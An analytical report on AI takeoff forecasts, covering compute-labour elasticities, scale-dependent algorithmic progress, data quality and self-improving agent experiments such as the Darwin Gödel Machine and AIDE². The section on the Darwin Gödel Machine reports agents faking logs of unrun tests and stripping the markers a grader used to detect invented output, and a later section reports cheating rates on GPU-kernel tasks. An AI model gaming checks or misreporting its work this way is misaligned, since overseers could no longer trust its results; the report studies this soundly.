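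This test is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu calculate experimental compute as one third of training compute for every firm and year, using a ratio from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. The same series therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which would explain much of its very close fit and could shift the estimate of σ even if the first version were right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with 90 percent going to experiments. A ratio that was wrong by a constant factor would not distort the estimate of σ, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Their conditions for acceleration are more useful than either of their values for σ.

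### The correction at an elasticity of 1

The Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1, lies between the two results and needs only growth rates and spending shares. Rough figures for OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 show how large the correction is. Compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, or 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold. Algorithmic efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1, which is threefold. If compute accounts for 0.67 of research spending, then

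g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

effective return on fixed hardware = 0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone would have given 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. Most of the fall from 1.3 comes from the last step. When only labour can grow, doubling it raises research effort by a third of a doubling, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. The share of compute is uncertain, but any value between 0.59 and 0.75 gives an effective return between about 0.2 and 0.4.

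Applying the same factor of one third to the earlier estimates lowers computer vision from 1.44 to 0.48 and reinforcement learning from 1.58 to 0.53. These figures may still be too high, because they are based on author counts and compute probably grew faster than the number of authors. Faster algorithmic progress would raise the effective return, but even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.0 and the effective return 0.67, still below the threshold. Crossing it would take efficiency growth of about 32-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 but far above its best guess.

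### How research could economise on compute

Forethought replies that the scarce input is experiments, which need less compute as algorithms improve. If so, both inputs to research grow during a takeoff, and the correction above is wrong to hold one of them fixed.

How much this helps depends on how closely the cost of experiments follows A. Let η be the number of doublings in experiments for each doubling of A. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the condition for acceleration becomes

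r · (1 − γ + γ·η) > 1

At η = 0 and γ = 2/3, the correction is again a factor of one third. At η = 1 the correction disappears, and so does the ceiling for σ below 1, because neither input is fixed any longer. If r is 2, an η of just over 0.25 is enough for acceleration. If r is 0.96, no value of η up to 1 is enough, so the reply can help only when the estimate of r is already above 1.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. On this view, better algorithms don't change the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient in the same proportion. There is some support for this view from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and whom Epoch AI cites as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

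Forethought answers first that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. Its second answer is that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, without any apparent slowing of algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly depend on such experiments, provided that the measured progress came from research. If part of it came from the growth of the training runs themselves, as the next subsection suggests, research may have slowed without the measurements showing it.

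Forethought also doubts that elasticities from factories apply. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within weeks. Factory data also measure the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one.

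Forethought suggests that researchers could save compute by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping failing runs early and removing waste throughout the software. They could also shift to work that needs little compute, such as improving the harness around a model. Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because it considers a ceiling below 10 times the present pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. Conversations with researchers informed that judgement. Those ceilings assume equal weights, and with two thirds of the weight on compute, the same judgement would require a σ of about 0.89 or more. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40 percent.

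### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Experimental compute affects how quickly researchers find improvements, and the size of the final training run may affect how much each improvement raises efficiency. The usual estimates assume that the gain is the same at every scale, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explicitly assumes that better algorithms raise the line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute without changing its slope. If some innovations make the line steeper, their benefit grows as training runs get larger, and measured efficiency can keep rising even when researchers discover nothing new.

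Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested for such effects experimentally. They first took a small modern language model and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The improvements included the activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), the encoding of word order, and the optimiser that adjusts the model's weights. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with a pre-2017 design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

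The total gain rises to about 76-fold when it includes published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (programs that cut text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The estimate from historical data was a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the missing progress appears to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes in three designs: a modern Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models; a "retro" Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017; and an LSTM, the standard design for text before that. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as compute increased. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the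 modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating these results gives a gap of about 77 times at 2017 levels of training compute and more than 350 times at 2023 levels.

The other scale-dependent change was in the recommended split of compute between a larger model and more training data. An early published rule, named after its lead author, Kaplan, recommended too little data, and the "Chinchilla" rule corrected it in 2022. The mistake reduced compute efficiency only slightly in small runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, assuming that developers had followed the Kaplan rule.

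Together, the tested innovations can account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the difference may reflect data, untested innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work as showing that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over eleven years, these rates compound to factors of roughly 90 and 24,000. The frontier rate matches the historical estimate, but Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct only part of that growth, a factor of 2.1 a year. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.37 at the small-scale rate and 0.83 at the frontier rate.

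The relevant rate for a forecast is how fast efficiency improves at a large but constant training scale. These experiments did not measure it, but it lies somewhere between the small-scale and frontier rates. The small-scale rate is too low because a takeoff would start with very large training runs, where an innovation like the Transformer has its full benefit. The frontier rate is too high because the training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, which kept increasing the benefit of discoveries already made.

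The measured rate of progress also depends on the design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no growth when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage over it stays at a factor of two.

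### A limiting case

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model. The usual approach takes capability, C, to be efficiency times training compute, T, so C = A·T. They replace this with

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms now raise capability only while A is smaller than T. When T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect because C cannot exceed T². If T then doubles to 200, C quadruples to 40,000. Someone who calculated efficiency in the usual way, as C divided by T, would see it double in that last step and attribute the increase to better algorithms, even though A stayed at 1,000.

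In such a world, capability on fixed hardware would stop at T² even if automated researchers produced brilliant algorithms. Historical estimates of r would not have revealed this limit, because efficiency and research effort would both have grown smoothly alongside compute. The model is deliberately extreme, and the experiments don't suggest so hard a limit, but a milder one would still matter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r, for example from 1.4 to 0.7, and Forethought concedes that it could very plausibly block a software explosion.

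The main counterargument is that researchers found algorithms suited to growing compute because compute was growing. A laboratory had little reason to look for the best methods for a fixed compute budget when next year's budget would be several times larger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that under a lasting constraint, AI researchers might search for such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this response directed technical change. It is a reasonable expectation, so past scale dependence does not prove that progress will depend on scale in future. But there is no estimate of how productive the redirected search would be. Gundlach and colleagues add that innovations that work well at large scale can look unimpressive in small trials, so a shortage of compute makes them harder to recognise as well as harder to use.

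The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation to frontier scale heroic because it spans about five orders of magnitude. Little has been published on how best to scale up an LSTM, and better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still keep their majority share if the difference in slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller. The study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have since improved in a year when training compute grew little, which scale dependence explains poorly, and it suspects that better data was responsible.

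### How much of the progress was data

DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. Efficiency gains of tenfold a year would compound to about a million-fold over that period, but Epoch AI observes that the two models' designs are not very different. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) argues that most of the progress not explained by growth in compute comes from better data, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

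According to Epoch AI's summary of the evidence he assembled, laboratories used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. The evidence also includes the revenue of Surge AI, a training data supplier, which was more than a billion dollars, and the billions that the leading laboratories spend on data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training data with those from better recipes for building a model. They trained small models using different combinations of published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, 10^19 arithmetic operations, the newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.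 Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The separate gains from data and recipe did not multiply here either. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while the product of the separate gains is 44 times. The yearly rate is close to the 1.5 times that Cunningham and colleagues report for small models. This agreement is some evidence that progress at small scale is much slower than threefold a year, although both figures leave out post-training.

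Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by preventing instabilities and memory shortages. Experiments on small models cannot detect this benefit. Careful filtering of training text may also matter less for large models, which have spare capacity and need as much text as they can get.

Some gains from data are also the wrong kind to drive a takeoff. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance for about 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of progress usually count only the small model's compute, so this appears as a more than thirtyfold gain, but distillation alone does not make the small model better than the larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related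 objection to three estimates that agree on a rate of three- or fourfold a year. Two of them concern training and one concerns running costs, and the paper attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation. An automated laboratory would still benefit from running more copies of existing systems at lower cost, but this would not substitute for having better systems.

If data produced much of the efficiency gain, counts of researchers leave out much of the effort, because they omit the experts who write demonstrations and the firms that employ them. Suppose data work deserves a weight of 30 percent in research effort and grew fivefold a year while the rest tripled. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would then imply an r of 0.88 instead of 1.

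### Whether automated researchers could improve data

A large role for data favours acceleration in one respect, because many past improvements were of a kind that an automated researcher could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked best. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The gains from better data may also depend less on the size of the final training run than the Transformer's did. If so, fixed hardware would limit progress less. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone could sustain an explosion.

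But the stock of human text is finite. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection can achieve only so much. Cunningham and colleagues also regard filtering pretraining data as a one-time gain. They see more room for growth in post-training data, which AI systems could help produce.

Forethought describes a further obstacle. Past improvements raised the average quality of data toward the level of the best human work, by filtering out bad text or paying experts. These methods can't raise quality beyond that level, so AI systems would have to create better examples than any they had seen, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one, which would take compute. AI systems would also lack data on new techniques. Current models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of human explanations and programs,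 but none would exist for a method that an AI system had just invented.

Forethought expects these obstacles to slow a takeoff by less than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating, because it thinks they make every step harder by about the same amount. In the Jones law, this would lower the constant θ, which sets the pace, and leave r unchanged. But if each further rise in quality above the human level were harder to achieve than the last, the obstacles would instead change β and lower r. Forethought has no measurement that distinguishes the two cases, though it notes that in many areas data are already close to the level of the best human work. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the added difficulty is probably small.

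## Self-improving agent experiments and what they found

In a self-improvement run, AI agents do the research, whereas people did the research behind the historical estimates. The agents work on the harness around a language model, a much smaller target than a training method. A run can show whether agents find improvements without human help. It can also test whether a better system is better at producing its successor, a claim that arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on. The first result is easy to mistake for the second, because scores can rise round after round while the agent gets no better at making improvements.

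### The loop and what stays fixed

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic software, so recent systems test changes on benchmark tasks instead. After each test, a selection rule determines whether to keep the new version and which agent to modify next.

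An early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, is a program that improves other programs and is then given its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026), which reviews this line of work, reports that the optimizer's average performance rose from round to round when it ran on GPT-4 and fell when it ran on weaker models. This kind of self-improvement apparently needs a model above some level of ability.

Three later systems have well-documented runs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets coding agents rewrite themselves and keeps every version that still works. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule for choosing which agent to rewrite. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves a research agent instead of a coding agent.

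| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the new version | The chosen agent itself | The chosen agent itself | A separate, human-built agent |
| Model used for rewriting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Model used on test tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Length of the run | 80 rewrites | 800 task attempts | 99 rewrites |
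| Which agent to rewrite next | High scorers with few offspring | Agents whose whole lineage scores well | The best agent so far |

For the first two systems, the table describes the runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. For all three systems, people chose the model weights, test tasks, budget and selection rule in advance, and the system was not supposed to change them during the run.

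Using the same tasks in every round makes scores comparable, but higher scores can be misleading. *RRSI* (2026), which proposes a way to restrain self-improvement loops, warns that apparent progress may then come from fitting the benchmark, from noise or from needless complexity. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) adds that improvement slows or stalls once the agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure.

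### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The run starts with one deliberately simple agent that can execute shell commands and can view or overwrite files only as a whole. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one new feature, written as an ordinary request to a programmer. The parent then implements the feature in its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit a codebase, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

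The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score, α, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on n, the number of working offspring it already has. Each agent receives the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

and the system picks agents in proportion to their weights. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 when it has no offspring and 0.05 when it has nine. An agent that solves only 20 percent and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.047. So after nine successful rewrites, a strong agent is hardly more likely to be chosen than a weak one that nobody has tried to improve. Every agent with an imperfect score keeps some chance of selection.

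Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages. To limit the cost of testing, they gave each new agent ten tasks first, and only agents that passed this stage attempted 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest then attempted another 140. This run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The leading open-source agent built by people scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

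On the Polyglot subset used during the run, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. On the full benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2 percent and the best agent 30.7 percent. A drop like this is expected when a system picks the best of dozens of agents by their scores on 50 tasks, because the winner is partly lucky. The same bias probably inflates the SWE-bench score, but by less, because luck matters less over 200 tasks.

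Most of the improvements were practical. The editor could now show selected lines and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. The agent now made several attempts at a task, had a model choose the best, and kept a record of what it had already tried. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

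Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements are general, and the evidence for this is good on SWE-bench. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The evidence is weaker for the Polyglot agent, which evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini. It beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point when run on either of two Claude models.

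Higher scores can also come from cheating. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes agents that faked logs of software tests they had never run and later treated the logs as real. In a side experiment that rewarded agents for not inventing tool output, some got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented output.

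### Keeping the modifier fixed

Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at rewriting agents. They tested this assumption with an ablation (a repeat of the experiment with one component removed) in which the starting agent wrote every new version in all 80 rounds. Improved agents still entered the archive and supplied code for further changes, but never made the changes themselves. Other ablations simplified the rule for choosing which archived agent to modify.

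| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before the run | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always rewrite the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always rewrite the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

With the modifier fixed, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, about 60 percent of the full system's gain in each case. Most of the progress therefore didn't require improving the modifier. The other 40 percent is evidence that a better coding agent is better at making coding agents.

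Part of the reason is that better agents produce fewer broken rewrites. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3 percent of rewrites produced an agent that could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent did all the rewriting. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26, so the full system had more candidates to choose from. More reliable programming is an advantage in an improver, but a narrower one than better ideas. The ablation was a weak test for better ideas, because the same fixed o1 model decided what to improve in both versions.

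The comparison also held the number of rewrites equal, but not the spending. The full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-modifier run about $10,000. Better agents tend to cost more to run, and they qualify for more tests. Zhang and colleagues report that progress with the fixed modifier tapered off quickly, so another $12,000 probably would not have closed the gap, but they did not test this.

Chance is harder to rule out. Even with 200 tasks per agent, the choice of tasks alone gives the 11-point difference on SWE-bench a standard error of about 5 points, and two runs of the same system would also differ. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so that system is fairly stable. If the fixed-modifier version varies as little, a gap of ten points or more is unlikely to be luck. The gap is probably real, but the fixed version has only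 one published score per benchmark.

The selection rule mattered at least as much as the modifier. Always rewriting the best agent lowered the score about as much as holding the modifier fixed, and keeping only the latest agent removed nearly all the progress. People wrote the selection rule, and the agents could not change it.

### Own scores and the success of descendants

If a high coding score made an agent a good improver, high scorers should have the most successful descendants. Wang and colleagues checked this in completed runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that always rewrites its best version. Across all agents with descendants, they calculated the correlation between an agent's own score and the highest score that any of its descendants reached.

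The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the system and the benchmark. At 0.44, an agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how good its best descendant becomes, and at 0.27 it accounts for less than a tenth. An agent's own score is therefore a poor basis for selection.

However, the correlation is weak partly because of how the data are structured. The starting agent has one of the lowest scores in a run, yet every other agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best agent in the run. Agents that appear late may have excellent scores but only one or two descendants. Both patterns lower the correlation, however good the agents are at rewriting, and so does noise in scores based on few tasks. An agent also both writes the next version and supplies the code being modified, so a descendant's success could come from the agent's skill at rewriting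 or from the code it started with. The result is good evidence against choosing parents by score alone, but weaker evidence that coding ability and the ability to improve agents differ.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, a biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks that members of the clade have passed divided by the number they have attempted. When Wang and colleagues tested this estimate as a predictor, they left out the branch containing the best descendant so that its results would not count toward the prediction. The correlation rose to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, with each agent weighted by the number of tests behind its estimate.

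The system also decides separately when to rewrite agents and when to test them. It can assign one more task to any agent in the tree instead of giving each new agent a full set of tests, and it stops spending money on agents that fail early. All three systems began with the same agent and had up to 800 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 |
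| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 30.5 |

On SWE-bench, the final agents solved 30, 32 and 34 of the 60 tasks, so the ranking depends on gaps of only two tasks. SICA also hit repeated errors and stopped after fewer than half of its attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage in computer time is clearer. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though partly because it ran more work in parallel. In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, its score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

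The starting agent in the short comparison came from the Darwin Gödel Machine with only minor changes. It solved 40 percent of the tasks with GPT-5 mini, whereas the original agent had solved 20 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching to a newer model therefore raised the simple agent's score by about two thirds as much as 80 rewrites had. Starting from 40 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine added 13 points instead of 30, although it also had a smaller testing budget.

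### AIDE²: research agents under a fixed budget

Repairing software is only a small part of AI research. AIDE² selects agents by how well they do research tasks, so it is closer to the process that takeoff forecasts are about. It has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise. It proposes a change, runs the modified code, checks the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both language model calls and running the code. It then submits one solution. The three families of tasks are training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for optimisation contest problems, and improving the harnesses of other AI systems.

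The system grades the solution on private data that the agent has never seen. An agent's grade, g, is the average over all T tasks,

g = (1/T) · Σ (private score on task t)

and the system averages several runs of each task to reduce noise.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher hidden grade. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the score visible to the agent, so a system that used the visible score would have accepted them.

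The fixed budget also addresses the common problem that an agent can score higher simply by making more attempts. *Dalek* cites research in which automatically rewriting harnesses did not consistently beat making more attempts on the same budget. In AIDE² every research agent can spend the same amount on a task, so a higher grade means the agent used the money better. That amount does not include the cost of searching for the better agent.

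The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified version of AIDE, a research agent that Weco AI published in 2025. It keeps a tree of solutions and always tries to improve the one with the highest score. For comparison, Srikanth and colleagues use the company's production agent, here called AIDE-human, which people developed over two years. AIDE-human scored higher than six other research agents on FML-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, though the margins among the leaders were small.

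The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. The system accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing AIDE-human's 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four proposals.

Each accepted rewrite raised the grade by 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or more of the smaller gains could be luck. Picking the highest of many noisy grades also inflates the final grade. The grade alone would therefore be weak evidence of improvement, and most of the support for it comes from tests that weren't used to select rewrites.

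### Results on held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues ran the agents on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research codebases. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, requires the agent to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85. The table gives one standard error after each score, and higher scores are better throughout.

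| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The improvement over the starting agent is solid. It exceeds three standard errors on the first three benchmarks. In the weather task, AIDE₈₅ found nearly the same good solution in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each found a comparable one at most once. Only ALE-Bench shows a further clear gain between steps 47 and 85.

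AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-built agent, AIDE-human, is less general. AIDE₈₅ is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human did no better there than the simple starting agent, despite two years of human work. On MLE-Bench the lead is about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are level. The weather result is striking, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. Srikanth and colleagues' phrase "matches or exceeds" is accurate, since AIDE₈₅ matches AIDE-human in two cases and clearly leads in one or two.

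The improved harness also helped other models, though unevenly. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the new harness, AIDE₈₅, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the old one, AIDE₀. Part of that gap arose because AIDE₀ sometimes filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, and had to stop early. On MLE-Bench, switching Fable 5 from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ changed its results by no more than one standard error.

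### What the accepted rewrites changed

AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tries descends from a single draft. AIDE₈₅ maintains five approaches, such as a conservative revision, an aggressive rewrite and a combination of several methods. It divides effort among them using a standard statistical rule that favours approaches with good results or few trials. Every five steps, it takes the best solution and continues it under a different approach, which lets it escape a dead end without losing its progress.

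The second large change concerned memory. AIDE₀ put the full history of earlier attempts into each prompt, so prompts grew throughout a run. AIDE₈₅ used a short summary and added recent error messages only if at least 15 percent of its attempts had failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 times shorter than those of AIDE₀ on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed dollar budget allows more attempts. But lower cost cannot fully explain the improvement, because AIDE₈₅ also beat AIDE₀ on FML-Bench, which limited the number of steps instead of dollars.

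Some changes made no difference. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored high by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They say it is unclear which of the accumulated changes matter.

Another rewrite repaired the test itself. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that prevents this. The patch is sensible and doesn't exploit the fault, but some of the rise in the grade may come from the script no longer crashing rather than from better research. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

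The rejected proposals included many standard ideas from the study of search algorithms: separate populations that exchange solutions, tournaments judged by a language model, majority votes among several answers, and different rules for when to restart. Voting was never kept, apparently because the money spent on extra model calls could have paid for more attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues found less cheating after selecting agents by score, although such selection might have encouraged it. They asked agents to speed up small graphics-processor programs, then ran the programs inside the training of a real model. They counted a case as cheating if the program crashed there or lost more than half of its measured speed-up. Over 38 cases, the cheating rate fell from 55 percent for AIDE₀ to 39 percent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 percent for AIDE₈₅. The rate for AIDE-human was also 39 percent. Hidden grading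 is a plausible cause of the decline, since it penalises solutions that only look good to the agent, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

### The ignition test

AIDE-human wrote all 99 proposals in the main run, so no improved agent did any of the improving. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite became the code that the next proposal modified. Like the fixed-modifier version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the run used the same modifier throughout, but this modifier was much stronger. The run shows that an agent can improve a weaker agent enough to be outperformed by it on a set of research tasks, but not whether the improved agent would be better than AIDE-human at improving agents.

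Ignition is the point at which an improved agent drives the loop better than the agent that made it. Srikanth and colleagues regard this as necessary for diminishing returns to turn into accelerating ones. In their ignition test, they started six new 50-step runs from AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run. AIDE₄₇ wrote the proposals in three of the new runs and AIDE-human wrote them in the other three, with everything else the same.

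The average final grade was 0.780 in runs led by AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 in runs led by AIDE-human. The AIDE₄₇ runs reached roughly their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the AIDE-human runs. Each side had only three runs, and their results varied widely, so Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and don't claim that AIDE₄₇ led to better or faster results. More runs would have been too expensive because every step requires a full set of research tasks.

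The result is rightly called inconclusive, and a larger experiment of the same design might be inconclusive too. Both averages are very close to 0.778, where the main run ended. If about 0.78 is the best this kind of harness can do on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, a good driver and a mediocre one will reach the same grade and differ only in speed. The possible twofold difference in speed is therefore the more interesting result, and the one that most needs repeating.

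The ignition test compared AIDE₄₇ with a driver that people had spent two years developing, and AIDE₄₇ performed about as well. Nobody ran the loop with AIDE₀ as the driver, so the test cannot show how much the first 47 steps had improved the agent's ability to improve others. If AIDE₀ had done much worse, the run would have greatly increased that ability and still failed the ignition test. If AIDE₀ had done equally well, the driver's harness would hardly matter.

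### Other tests of a better improver

Several systems from 2026 allow similar comparisons, and *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides the cleanest. It took a system that had already gone through one round of improvement and improved it again, once with the original improver and once with a rewritten improver. Both improvers had the same starting system, budget and hidden tests. The original improver added 4.9 points on average and the rewritten one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. Gains still shrank from round to round, but with the rewritten improver, scores levelled off later and at a higher point.

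The differences in other experiments are mostly smaller than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that writes instructions for agents and also revises its own procedure for writing them. The revised procedure led to a pass rate of 60.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the original. In *SelfSearch* (2026), leaving all the rewriting to the starting agent reduced the average SWE-bench score by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier rounds reduced it by 2.1 and 2.9 points, so keeping those records helped about as much as having improved agents do the rewriting.

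Skill at improving agents may also be limited to one domain. *Hyperagents* (2026) tested whether agents that had evolved in one setting were better at producing agents for another, the grading of olympiad-level mathematics. Agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine showed a gain of about zero, while "hyperagents", which can also revise their own procedure for making changes, showed substantial gains. It seems that becoming better at coding does not give a system a general ability to improve agents, but that it can gain some of this ability if it can rewrite its improvement procedure.

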